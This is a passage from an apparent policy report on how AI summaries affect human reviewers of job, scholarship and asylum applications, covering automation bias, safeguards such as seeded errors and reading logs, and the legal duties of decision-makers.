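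Other research on chatbots found similar habits. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. In the experiments by Aka and colleagues, recruiters who had AI interview reports also typically ignored the link to the video and transcript.

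However, sources can help even when people seldom open them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants over-relied less on answers that listed sources, although they opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had chosen the sources for their accuracy. The paper suggests that seeing the names of reputable sources may partly explain the result. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), earlier research found that people who verified sources were better at deciding when to rely on an AI's answer, though they still over-relied on it somewhat.

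This benefit probably would not carry over to a summary of an application. A web user can learn something from seeing that an answer cites a government health site rather than a blog, but in a selection process every link leads to the applicant's own file. Reviewers already know the letter exists, so seeing "[letter 2]" after a sentence doesn't help them judge whether the sentence is fair. If an organisation adds links without counting how often reviewers use them, reviewers may trust the summary more without reading any more of the file.

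### Quotations, warnings and lists of questions

Quoting the applicant avoids some of the problems with paraphrase. If Dana's summary quoted "by the end of the year we had cut waste by a third", the model could not understate her success by rewording it. But quotations are longer than paraphrases, so a summary of the same length has to omit more. A summary that quoted only "Dana can be blunt" would still be unfair.

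None of the experiments above compared quotation with paraphrase in a summary. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studies a closely related choice: whether to show people the full source, retrieved passages or an AI's explanation when they check AI-extracted data. It notes a lack of evidence on how people use such material to make decisions.

Summaries can also mark statements in which the model has low confidence, so that reviewers know where to look. In *To Trust or to Think*, some participants saw a message giving the AI's confidence whenever it was low. They did no better than people who saw only the AI's suggestion and explanation.

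The X-ray experiment shows a further risk in how the AI's opinion is displayed. A red triangle appeared next to a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60%, and the triangle itself seems to have swayed the radiologists. Among those who saw the AI's opinion from the start, 20% reported the finding when its confidence was just below that level and 48% when it was just above. Among those who had judged first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The radiologists could also see the exact confidence, so a difference of a few points should have mattered little.

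If a summary marks three sentences as doubtful, a reviewer may assume the rest are accurate. Marking also can't reveal omissions, such as the Polish, because the summary has no sentence about them to mark.

An index would do less of the reviewer's thinking. It would list where things are without saying what they amount to:

- Stock system and its results: statement, second and third sentences
- Response to criticism: manager's letter, second sentence
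- Languages: manager's letter, last sentence

A reviewer has to open the letter to find out which languages Dana speaks. A list of questions, such as "How did Dana respond to the complaint in 2022?", works the same way. The wording still matters, because "Why did a volunteer complain about Dana?" makes her look worse. Either format can leave out a passage, and a reviewer who reads only the listed ones will miss it.

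The experiments above did not test an index or a list of questions on its own. The closest evidence comes from *Traceable Text*, where participants used the links as an index to their own medical notes. One said the links made them "want to read the note a little more". This is encouraging, but reviewers may be less curious about an applicant's file than people are about their own health.

### Who should read what?

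An organisation can also require reviewers to read only some files in full. A common-sense rule is to read borderline cases and refusals in full, because a mistake there is most likely to harm the applicant. None of the experiments compared this rule with another.

The reading time this rule requires depends on how many applicants the organisation turns down. If a scholarship fund rejects 340 of 400 applicants and a file takes 20 minutes, reading every rejected file takes 113 hours. An office that refuses only a small share of its cases could follow the rule with little extra reading. However, if refusing someone requires an hour of reading and accepting them requires five minutes, a reviewer who is behind on targets has a reason to accept.

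Reading only the borderline files saves time, but reviewers can't reliably identify those files from the summaries, because a summary can obscure an applicant's main strength. Reviewers should sort the files by their own judgement of the documents, even if they have read only some of those documents.

A summary seems safer when the reviewer has already read the file. A reviewer who read it three weeks ago can use the summary to prepare for a committee meeting, and may notice if it contradicts what they remember. *First Impressions* offers some indirect support, since the summary had less than half the influence on people who had already read the reviews. But those people had read the reviews minutes earlier, and after three weeks a reviewer may remember so little that the summary replaces their memory of the file.

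Finally, one member of a panel could read the file without the summary. If the summary omits a fact, this person can still bring it up. The role needs to be assigned to a named person, or each member may leave the reading to another. That person could still fail to persuade the other members, who have all read the same summary. This arrangement is untested too.

### A workflow for 400 applications

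Suppose a scholarship fund has 400 applications, five reviewers and room for 60 finalists, whom the reviewers discuss as a panel. The times below are assumptions:

- A full file takes 20 minutes to read. The personal statement and letters take ten of these, and the transcript and further essays take the other ten.
- Recording a score and a reason takes one minute.
- Reading the summary takes two minutes, including a look at one or two links.
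- Before the panel meets, a reviewer needs five minutes to recall a finalist from the file, or two minutes from the summary.

The fund could then work as follows:

1. A reviewer reads the statement and letters and records a provisional score, with a reason that refers to a passage. The summary is not yet available.
2. The summary appears beside the file, with quotations and links. The reviewer can change the score, but the first one stays on record.
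3. A second reviewer, who never sees that applicant's summary, reads 80 files in full. Fifty are borderline on the provisional scores, and 30 come at random from the clear rejections.
4. Before the panel meets, the first reviewer uses the summary as a reminder. The second reviewer argues from the file.

With AI summaries and no safeguards, the reviewers would read 400 summaries and open only the 80 files that looked best, whereas without AI they would read every file once and 80 of them twice.

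| Reading hours | No AI | Summary, no safeguards | Summary with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at 400 applications | 133.3 | 13.3 | 86.7 |
| Full reading of 80 files | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Recalling 60 finalists | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 165.0 | 42.0 | 115.3 |
| Per reviewer | 33.0 | 8.4 | 23.1 |

The summary saves 123 hours without safeguards and about 50 hours with them. The difference is the 11 minutes per file that reviewers spend reading and scoring before they see the summary. They still save time with the safeguards because they leave the other half of most files unread. If they had to read everything before seeing the summary, the total would rise to 182 hours, 17 more than with no AI.

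With the safeguards, which take the fund an extra 73 hours, a reviewer would have the decisive fact in front of them for about 12 more applicants, or one for every six hours. This estimate assumes that 5% of the summaries, or 20, omit a decisive fact, and that these are spread evenly, so 16 are among the 320 files that nobody reads in full. It also assumes that three quarters of the missing facts are in the statement or letters. The true number could be higher, because an applicant whose summary omits a strength is less likely to be among the 80 that look best. It could also be lower, because a tired reviewer may miss a fact that is on the page.

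The evidence is stronger for some safeguards than for others. "Untested" here means that none of the experiments above tested the safeguard, though a test may exist elsewhere.

| Safeguard | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a score before the summary appears | Tested elsewhere | Less agreement with the AI among veterinary radiologists; among the public, a better first judgement that mostly did not survive |
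| Keeping the first score on record | Untested | |
| Links to passages | Tested elsewhere | Large benefit for readers of short medical notes; no change in editing among researchers |
| Quotations in place of paraphrase | Untested | |
| Full reading of borderline files | Untested | |
| Full reading of some clear rejections | Untested | |
| A second reviewer who never sees the summary | Untested | |
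| Using the summary only as a reminder | Untested | Shoppers were less swayed by a summary after reading the reviews, but only minutes later |

No safeguard in the table qualifies as "tested in selection". If its reviewers don't have time for the full workflow, the fund could start testing one. Suppose the reviewers have 15 hours each, or 75 in total. After the 80 full readings, the reminders and a summary for everyone, they have 33 hours left, enough to read the statement and letters first for 180 applicants. If the fund chooses those 180 at random, it can compare their scores with those of the other 220 and see whether reading first changed who became a finalist.

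## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers still read?

The most direct test is to put known errors into some AI summaries and count how many the reviewers catch. Logs of what reviewers read, and questions about the file, can then help explain the result. Exam boards and airports already test their staff with planted items, but the experiments behind the method mostly used students. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper about software, proposes such tests for people who review the work of AI agents and says that nobody has yet run or published a comparable one. The evidence from selectors is no better.

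### Surveys, rules and override rates

Asking reviewers is easy, but their answers can mislead, because people can doubt an automated aid and still follow it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task with an aid that told them which buttons to press. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students estimated 82%, so they would have appeared sceptical in a survey. Six instructions contradicted gauges on the same screen, which the students knew were always accurate. On average they followed about four of the six, and only one student rejected them all.

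In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one said of being busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

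Neither a rule that reviewers must read everything nor a checklist shows an organisation whether they do. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether people detect bad output. One of its sample checklist items is that the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much. An office could tick that box for every reviewer even if nobody had opened a file that month. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer has no practical capacity to judge independently.

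Managers may also look at how often reviewers override the AI, which for summaries means how often they correct them. A low rate can mean either that the summaries are good or that nobody checks them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore suggests comparing this rate with the AI's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing.

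That is true only over a large number of files. In the earlier example with a 2% error rate, about one careful reviewer in five would correct nothing in the first 100 files. If a reviewer corrected nothing in 1,000 files, carelessness would be a much better explanation than luck.

A high rate is not necessarily good either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overruled correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, so someone has to check whether the corrections were right.

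### What a reading log can rule out

A reading log records which documents a reviewer opened and for how long. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading, a transcript of 15,000 words takes about 62 minutes. A reviewer who had it open for ten minutes would have had to read 1,500 words a minute to finish it, so that visit was not a full read. To allow for fast readers, an organisation could assume 500 words a minute and count only visits shorter than half an hour as incomplete reads.

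A long visit in the log doesn't prove that the reviewer read the whole file, because they may have gone to lunch. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while an AI agent worked in the background. They also warn that constant clicking may be routine and that a long pause may be careful thought. Nor does a short visit prove that the reviewer skipped the material, since they may have printed the transcript or conducted the interview themselves.

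Reviewers who know the system times them can leave the file open while they answer email, or scroll to the last page and back. The organisation can make this harder by counting only time in the active window and recording each page separately, but a reviewer could still turn the pages slowly while looking at a phone. A minimum reading time would therefore mostly lead reviewers to keep files open longer.

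Logs are more useful for finding files that nobody could have read. They also help when the organisation knows what a summary left out. Suppose a summary omits a second arrest that the claimant mentions on page 30 of the transcript. If the log shows that the reviewer never opened page 30, the organisation can conclude, without estimating reading speed, that the reviewer almost certainly decided without knowing about the arrest.

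### Questions that only the file can answer

An organisation can test whether reviewers took in the file by asking them about a fact that matters to the decision and appears in the file but not in the summary. For Dana, the food bank applicant, the question could be "Which language has she taught herself?" Reviewers should answer soon after the decision, without reopening the file. Because people forget things they have read, the organisation also needs to compare their scores with those of reviewers who had the same file but no summary.

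*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervised exam that software generates from a research manuscript to test whether its supposed authors understand it. The scores separated papers that participants had written from papers they had not with an AUC of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen score on a participant's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on someone else's about 90% of the time. It would be harder to tell which reviewers had read a file this way, because someone who has read a file once knows it much less well than an author knows a paper.

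*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) goes further, and proposes that auditors question researchers at AI companies about work that AI largely produced for them. The auditors would prepare without telling the researchers, then call a meeting with too little notice for them to catch up. The researchers could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. They would have to show that they understood the work when they approved it. If they failed, any release that depends on the work would have to wait until they had remedied the failure.

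An organisation can audit a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If a share p of the work would fail, n random audits have a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 audits give a 99% chance when the failure rate is 25%. When the rate is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

An admissions office could use the same numbers to decide how many files to ask about, provided its questions reliably reveal when someone has not read the file. Its audits could be much shorter than the 90-minute maximum Bodkin and colleagues suggest. But they would have to happen the same day, because a researcher may work on one project for months while an admissions reader sees hundreds of applicants. The proposal is untested, so it is mainly useful here as a design.

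### Threat images on baggage scans

Airport screeners rarely see the bombs, guns and knives they look for. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a threat to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the system shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise lack, and measures their performance. A screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take further training.

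Seeded errors in AI summaries would work in a similar way. It matters whether they also improve attention or only measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied this question with psychology students in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and attempts to prevent this have often failed. In one earlier experiment, showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Showing reviewers a list of unopened pages might likewise fail to make them read more thoroughly.

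In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among twelve shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 test displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, improved detection on the ordinary displays without producing more false alarms. The tests raised the share of all displays with a target from 10% to 25%. In a later experiment, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain it.

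When 160 students had to look for both a T and an O, tests that contained only one of the letters did not help them find the other. An organisation that tests its reviewers only with planted wrong numbers may therefore get reviewers who check numbers but still miss omissions.

Becker and colleagues also tracked the eyes of 32 students. The students found 75.6% of the targets when test displays were included and 68.0% when they weren't. But on displays with no target, they looked at about 17 of the 24 items either way. The tests had changed where the students looked first but not how much they looked at. Reviewers might likewise learn to go straight to the page where seeded errors tend to be.

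These students were searching for letters, which is very different from reading a reference. Becker and colleagues say only that the system might directly benefit airport screeners, because airports have mainly used it for training and monitoring. Seeding is therefore better established as a way to measure attention than as a way to maintain it.

The reading-cost inequality gives another reason to expect some benefit from seeding errors. In that example, the reviewer stopped reading once fewer than 8.3% of summaries had a decisive error. If the real rate is 2%, and missing a seeded error is as bad for the reviewer as missing a real one, seeding about 6.5% of the files would make reading worthwhile again.

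### What does 30 out of 40 mean?

Suppose the scholarship fund with 400 applications and five reviewers puts one error into each of 40 summaries, eight per reviewer, and the reviewers catch 30 of them, or 75%. With only 40 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 86%. The fund can say that its reviewers catch more than half of such errors, but not whether they miss one in seven or two in five.

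The fund can learn much less from a single reviewer's score. A reviewer who catches six of eight seeded errors also scores 75%, but the interval runs from about 41% to 93%. To know one reviewer's rate to within five percentage points, the fund would need about 290 seeded errors, or 36 rounds of applications at eight per round. A ranking of the five reviewers by score would mostly reflect luck. An extreme score can still be informative, because a reviewer who normally catches 75% of errors would miss all eight only about once in 65,000 rounds.

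The average can also hide which errors reviewers miss. If 20 of the 40 seeded errors are false facts and 20 are omissions, a score of 30 could mean that reviewers caught 19 false facts, which is excellent, but only 11 omissions, which is worrying. The fund should also count how often reviewers object to correct summaries, because someone who flags everything will catch every seeded error.

A seeded error must be one that only the file can reveal. If the fund changes Dana's four staff to 400 in the summary, a reviewer may notice without opening the file. Changing four to 14 tests whether the reviewer checked the file. The fund also needs to save the reviewer's correction, not just the final score, because a reviewer can reject Dana for an unrelated reason without noticing the mistake.

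### Protecting applicants from the test

A seeded error could deprive a real applicant of a place, and exam boards have a good way to prevent this. In England, senior examiners choose some real answers before marking begins and agree on the correct mark for each. The boards then mix these answers into the examiners' ordinary work. An examiner who gives the wrong mark fails the test. According to *Exam marking* (2018), a blog post by the exams regulator Ofqual, the student still gets the agreed mark.

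Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) adds that these answers typically make up about 5% of an examiner's allocation, and that examiners mark them without knowing which they are or seeing the agreed mark. If an examiner strays too far from the agreed mark, the board stops them from marking until they retrain, according to Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory*. Examiners are a closer parallel to reviewers than airport screeners are, because they are professionals who assess real people. However, they mark the answer itself and have no summary to rely on.

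The scholarship fund could copy this method. Before the tests begin, two reviewers read each of the 40 chosen applications in full, without a summary, and agree on a score. A third reviewer then gets the altered summary. The fund uses the agreed score, whatever the third reviewer decides. At 20 minutes per file for each reader, the full readings take about 27 hours in total, but those 40 applicants get a more careful reading than most.

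As soon as the reviewer submits a decision, the system should reveal the error and replace the altered summary, so that it can't turn up in a committee's papers. One named person should keep the list of seeded files and confirm that the system has replaced every altered summary.

For asylum claims, closed cases with identifying details changed would be safer, because a mistake in handling a seeded file could endanger a claimant and an extra reading could lengthen their wait. But a caseworker may recognise an old case or notice that its country information is out of date.

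### Checking the summary or judging the case again

An organisation can check a sample of summaries against the files, as the Home Office did in its 203 checks. This measures the model's errors, but not how reviewers responded to them.

In a blind re-review, a second person decides the whole case from the primary materials without seeing the summary or the first decision. It is the equivalent of double marking, in which two examiners independently assess the same work. Exam boards use it alongside seeding, and *Quality of marking*, a guide to the data they submit, lists the two separately. Dana's application shows why an organisation might need more than one check:

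| What happened | Dip sample of summaries | Blind re-review |
|---|---|---|
| The summary omitted her Polish, but the reviewer read the letter and took it into account | Finds the omission | Probably agrees with the decision |
| The summary omitted her Polish and the reviewer did not read the letter | Finds the omission | May disagree with the decision |
| The summary was unfair in tone, and the reviewer read everything but followed it | May find the fault | May disagree with the decision |
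| The summary was accurate and the reviewer read nothing else | Finds nothing | Probably agrees with the decision |

Neither check would catch a reviewer who read only an accurate summary. Skipping the file does no harm in Dana's case, but it leaves the reviewer unprepared for a summary that is wrong. Logs, questions and seeded errors can reveal the habit before that happens.

Blind re-review is the only one of these methods that directly measures whether decisions would have been different. But careful reviewers disagree even without summaries, so detecting the effect of summaries takes many cases. Suppose two reviewers disagree on 15% of cases when neither has a summary, and summaries raise this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an organisation would need to re-review about 900 cases decided with summaries and 900 decided without, which would take 600 hours at 20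 minutes per file.

A smaller organisation can learn more by examining each disagreement. If the second reviewer names the deciding fact, the organisation can check whether the summary included it and whether the first reviewer opened the page it came from.

### Does it help if reviewers have to explain themselves?

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. They required participants in simulated flights to justify their strategies and results. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006), these participants less often missed problems that the automation had failed to report, less often followed its wrong instructions, and performed better overall.

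In a later experiment, 52 students identified enemies in simulated combat with the help of an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students made more errors with the less reliable aid, but that this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

The result for professionals was weaker. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested trained pilots in airline-style cockpits and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but they may have been more careful to begin with, and a manager can't create that feeling by announcing it. Bodkin and colleagues cite related work by Mosier when they predict that audits will make researchers try harder to understand their work.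 The pilot study is a reason to doubt that the effect will be large.

What reviewers feel accountable for may matter too. The recruiter who moved applicants forward "almost blindly" still felt responsible for the result. An organisation could also make reviewers accountable for explaining their decisions, by picking a decided file at random each week and asking the reviewer to show a colleague the passages for and against the decision. It should ask one named person, since Cummings notes that people feel less responsible when they work in a group.

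### Targets that leave no time to read

An organisation can sometimes discover that its reviewers aren't reading, without monitoring anyone, by comparing their targets with the time reading takes. At an ordinary speed, reading six transcripts of 15,000 words each takes more than six hours of a seven-hour day. A target of ten decisions a day allows 42 minutes per case, so reviewers who meet it are not reading every transcript in full at that speed, even if the rules require them to read it all.

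The evidence that targets reduce reading is mostly testimony. Most asylum caseworkers told the borders inspectorate that senior managers put quantity first. The AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked less when in a hurry. Neither source measured how much people read before and after a change in targets. An organisation with reading logs could do this quite easily.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overruling an AI should not harm the careers of staff whose managers count their output. The same should apply to opening the file. If a reviewer who spends an hour finding a missing fact falls behind a colleague who accepts the summary, planting errors to test reviewers will mostly reveal a problem that the output target created.

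### Will monitoring backfire?

Reviewers may reasonably see secret tests as a sign that their employer doesn't trust them. They may also try to score well on the checks, by keeping files open just so the log records it or by looking for the kinds of error managers tend to plant. Looking for planted errors could make them read applications less well.

This objection is strong against reading-time targets and individual league tables but weaker against varied seeded errors, because reviewers have to compare the summary with the file to catch them. The organisation can also tell staff that it runs tests, how many it runs and what happens to the results, and keep only the choice of files secret.

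Bodkin and colleagues want their audits to be blameless, with no disciplinary action and no effect on performance reviews. If an audit finds that nobody understands a piece of work, the work has to stop until somebody does. Reviewers would still have a reason to read, since they could otherwise have to redo work. Nobody has tested whether reviewers would trust such a system.

The scholarship fund could apply the same principle by publishing only the team's score and deciding in advance what score is too low. If the reviewers caught 15 of the 40 errors, the fund would withdraw the summaries, have someone reread the files that reviewers had decided using them, and check whether the workload left reviewers enough time to read.

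## What does the law require of the person who decides?

Courts generally let officials rely on a summary if it is accurate and includes everything that matters to the decision. They developed this rule in cases about ministers and their staff, long before AI. Newer laws on data protection and AI require real human involvement in some decisions, but give little guidance on whether that person must open the file.

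### Summaries written by staff

In the US Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States* (1936), firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that limited their fees. The law entitled them to a "full hearing". Another official heard their oral arguments, but the Secretary made the order. The firms alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

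The Court held that the firms had to have a chance to prove that the Secretary had not considered the evidence, because if he had not, he had not given them a hearing. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Assistants could take evidence, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it, but the Secretary still had to consider and appraise it himself. His order stated that he had carefully considered the entire record, but the Court refused to treat that statement as conclusive.

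The US Supreme Court later held the order void because the firms had not had a full hearing. But in its last ruling in the dispute, in 1941, it said that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he studied the record. American courts have since usually required strong evidence of bad faith before allowing such questions. The two DOGE officials' sworn testimony about which grant applications they had read is therefore unusual.

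In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986), Australia's highest court considered what a summary has to contain. A mining company had written to correct the information behind a proposed grant of Aboriginal land, but officials did not tell the minister. Chief Justice Gibbs said that a minister cannot be expected to read all the papers and may rely on a summary. He said that nobody can complain if the summary omits something insignificant, but the decision is unlawful if it omits a material fact that the minister is bound to consider, even if the minister did not know about the omission.

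In an asylum case, a second arrest would almost certainly be a material fact, but the name of the claimant's primary school usually would not. The legal test is narrower than this report's definition of an omission, because a fact can matter to a decision without the law requiring anyone to consider it.

According to Casemine's *National Association of Health Stores & Anor v. Department of Health*, the English Court of Appeal held in 2005 that ministers must know, or be told, enough to take account of everything legally relevant. It rejected the lower court's view that the law treats ministers as knowing whatever their civil servants know. The government had banned kava-kava, a herbal remedy for anxiety, despite the objections of a leading expert, Professor Ernst. The ban survived because the minister who signed the main order had been told that Ernst disagreed and had a summary of his objections.

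The judges were less willing to rely on a summary themselves. In *National Association of Health Stores and Another v Department of Health*, the government described the ministerial briefing to the court without producing it. The judges said they would have required the original if the parties had not accepted the description, because a court may read a document differently from a witness who describes it honestly.

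More recently, a judge quashed the government's approval of a road scheme near Stonehenge. The transport secretary had an expert panel's report, but Incorporated Council of Law Reporting's *R (Save Stonehenge WHS Ltd) v Transport Secretary* (2022) notes that he had neither the heritage impact statements nor a summary of them. Estates Gazette's *Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* reports that, under the principle the judge applied, a minister need not read every line but needs an adequate précis and briefing.

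The government then approved the road again. Campaigners objected that the weblinks in the new briefing were inadequate (*Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Limited v Secretary of State for Transport*, Court of Appeal, 2024). They lost on this and every other issue (*Save Stonehenge v Secretary of State for Transport Press Summary*, Court of Appeal, 2024).

### A minister who read 28 pages out of 241

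The most permissive of these rulings is the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). Joseph McQueen, an American who had been in prison, asked the immigration minister to restore his visa. He and his supporters sent letters, certificates and medical information, which together with the other material came to 213 pages. Officials gave the minister all of it, along with a 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing. The minister read only the summary and the draft before signing.

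The minister signed reasons saying that he had considered McQueen's documents, but the courts found that he had not. Two lower courts ruled against the minister, partly because McQueen's own handwriting and repeated pleas might have made a different impression from the summary. The High Court agreed that they might have, but upheld the decision. It called these differences matters of "elaboration or further detail", and said that any summary loses some of the original. A minister may read only the summary if it is accurate and covers the essential content in full.

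This rule gives applicants little protection against an unfair tone, like the one in the summary of Dana's reference. The High Court of Australia did accept that a summary may be inappropriate if it makes an argument lose its force, and quoted an earlier judge who thought that the decision-maker needs to read some submissions personally. However, McQueen had not identified any false statement, missing argument or loss of force, so the court did not have to decide how much distortion the law allows.

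### Can software take the official's place?

The rule about material facts is easy to apply to AI summaries. A refusal that ignores a second arrest has the same defect whether an official or a language model left the arrest out of the summary. It is less clear whether the permission to rely on an official's summary extends to one written by AI.

Judges let ministers rely on staff because ministers have too much to read and someone competent has read the material for them. The High Court allowed the minister to use a summary on the condition that it was accurate, but nobody can vouch for its accuracy if a model writes it and nobody reads the file.

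A caseworker is also in a different position from a minister. The judges were describing the head of a department, who has staff to read the file. An asylum caseworker is one of those staff, so if the caseworker reads only a summary, there may be no one in the department who has read the file.

Three barristers examined the Home Office's tools in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (March 2026). EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* names them as Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They see no problem under this part of public law if caseworkers use the summary as an aid and properly consider the whole transcript. If caseworkers instead rely on a summary that leaves out something relevant, the barristers see a significant risk that the decision is unlawful. In their view, it is not enough that the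 AI took the evidence into account.

They also argue that a decision based on an inaccurate summary could fail because of a material error of fact, and that claimants have a right to see the summary. Under English law, public bodies must make reasonable enquiries before making a decision. The barristers think this obliges the Home Office to find out how often the tool is wrong, whether it affects the quality of decisions, whether it is biased, and whether an alternative would work as well. They suggest, for example, a tool that lists the paragraphs where a claimant describes torture, without summarising them.

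But they write that, on the information available, caseworkers seem to be using the tools as an aid and keeping their own judgement.

Their argument is weakest where they infer how caseworkers read. They doubt that the tool could save time if caseworkers had to check every summary against the full transcript, so they suspect that caseworkers do not have to consider the whole transcript. But the time saved in the pilot does not show that caseworkers read less.

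The Home Office's published position also contradicts the barristers' complaint that they could find no clear instruction to read everything. The Home Office said in reply to a freedom of information request that the tool does not remove the requirement to review the full transcript, and the minister repeated this to Parliament in April. These statements do not address the barristers' call for technical measures that make caseworkers view the source, with an audit trail to show that they did.

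The McQueen case would probably be the government's best authority, although it does not bind English courts. A government lawyer could argue that an accurate summary is enough, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But the government would then have to show that its summaries are accurate, and specialists failed 15% of those checked after the rollout, even on the most favourable reading of the results. Asylum law is also stricter than the law in McQueen's case. The Immigration Rules require caseworkers to consider all material facts, and the courts examine these decisions especially closely.

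The opinion is advice to a campaign group, not a ruling, and it relies on public information. Its argument is persuasive for cases where a caseworker reads only the summary, but it cannot show how many caseworkers do this. These public-law principles also do not generally apply to private employers, whose duties come mainly from other laws.

### When does human involvement count?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions in some cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, but must then generally let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

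A recruiter who rejects someone after reading an AI summary has not obviously made a solely automated decision, because the summary proposed no outcome. But European data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". It should come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. A recruiter who never opens the application has not considered all the relevant data, even if they have the authority to change the decision.

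The EU Court of Justice widened Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts, and a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their score. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left unprotected, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

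A rejected applicant could try the same argument against a summary. If the summary calls her "unfocused" and the recruiter reads nothing else, the recruiter has arguably drawn strongly on an automated evaluation. The argument would be much weaker if the summary only listed her jobs in order. SCHUFA concerned a numerical probability, so it does not settle the question for either kind of summary.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of automated processing to evaluate a person. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. An asylum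 interview often contains such data, including a claimant's religion, politics or sexuality.

The Act does not say that meaningful involvement includes reading the primary materials. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), came closer to saying so in its earlier guidance on AI, which told reviewers to weigh up and interpret an AI's recommendation and to consider "all available input data". When an AI summarises an interview, the input data is the transcript. The ICO has since been revising its guidance on automated decisions, so this wording may change.

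Data protection law may also help applicants discover an omission. The barristers advising Open Rights Group point out that an AI summary of an interview contains personal data, so the claimant has rights to see it and have errors corrected. The law has an exemption for immigration control, but they cannot foresee how it would apply here. But a claimant who doesn't know a summary exists is unlikely to ask for it.

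### Is summarising only a preparatory task?

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, determines admission to education, or helps authorities examine asylum and visa applications. Research grants are not on the list, and the Act does not govern how the UK Home Office handles asylum claims.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, disregard it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias, so an organisation could train all its reviewers about the bias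 without changing how much of the file they read. The Act also requires logs, but these cover the AI system's operation and need not show whether anyone opened the file.

Article 6(3) may let a provider avoid these duties. It exempts a system on the high-risk list if the system poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and meets one of four conditions. One condition is that the system performs a "preparatory task" for an assessment.

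The Act's introductory text gives providers some support for classing summarising as a preparatory task. Its examples of such tasks include indexing, searching, translation, and "text and speech processing". A summary also comes before the assessment and need not recommend anything.

However, the same text bases the exemption on the output having very little potential to affect the assessment that follows. A summary can have a large effect, as it did on the shoppers who read one before the product reviews. If a reviewer reads only the summary, it is the only evidence for the assessment. The exemption would fit an index of the file better than a summary.

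For a summary that reviewers see first, the case against the exemption seems stronger. The provider has to document its own view before selling the tool, when it may know little about how reviewers will use it. The same software could have little influence in an office where everyone reads the file but a lot in one where nobody does.

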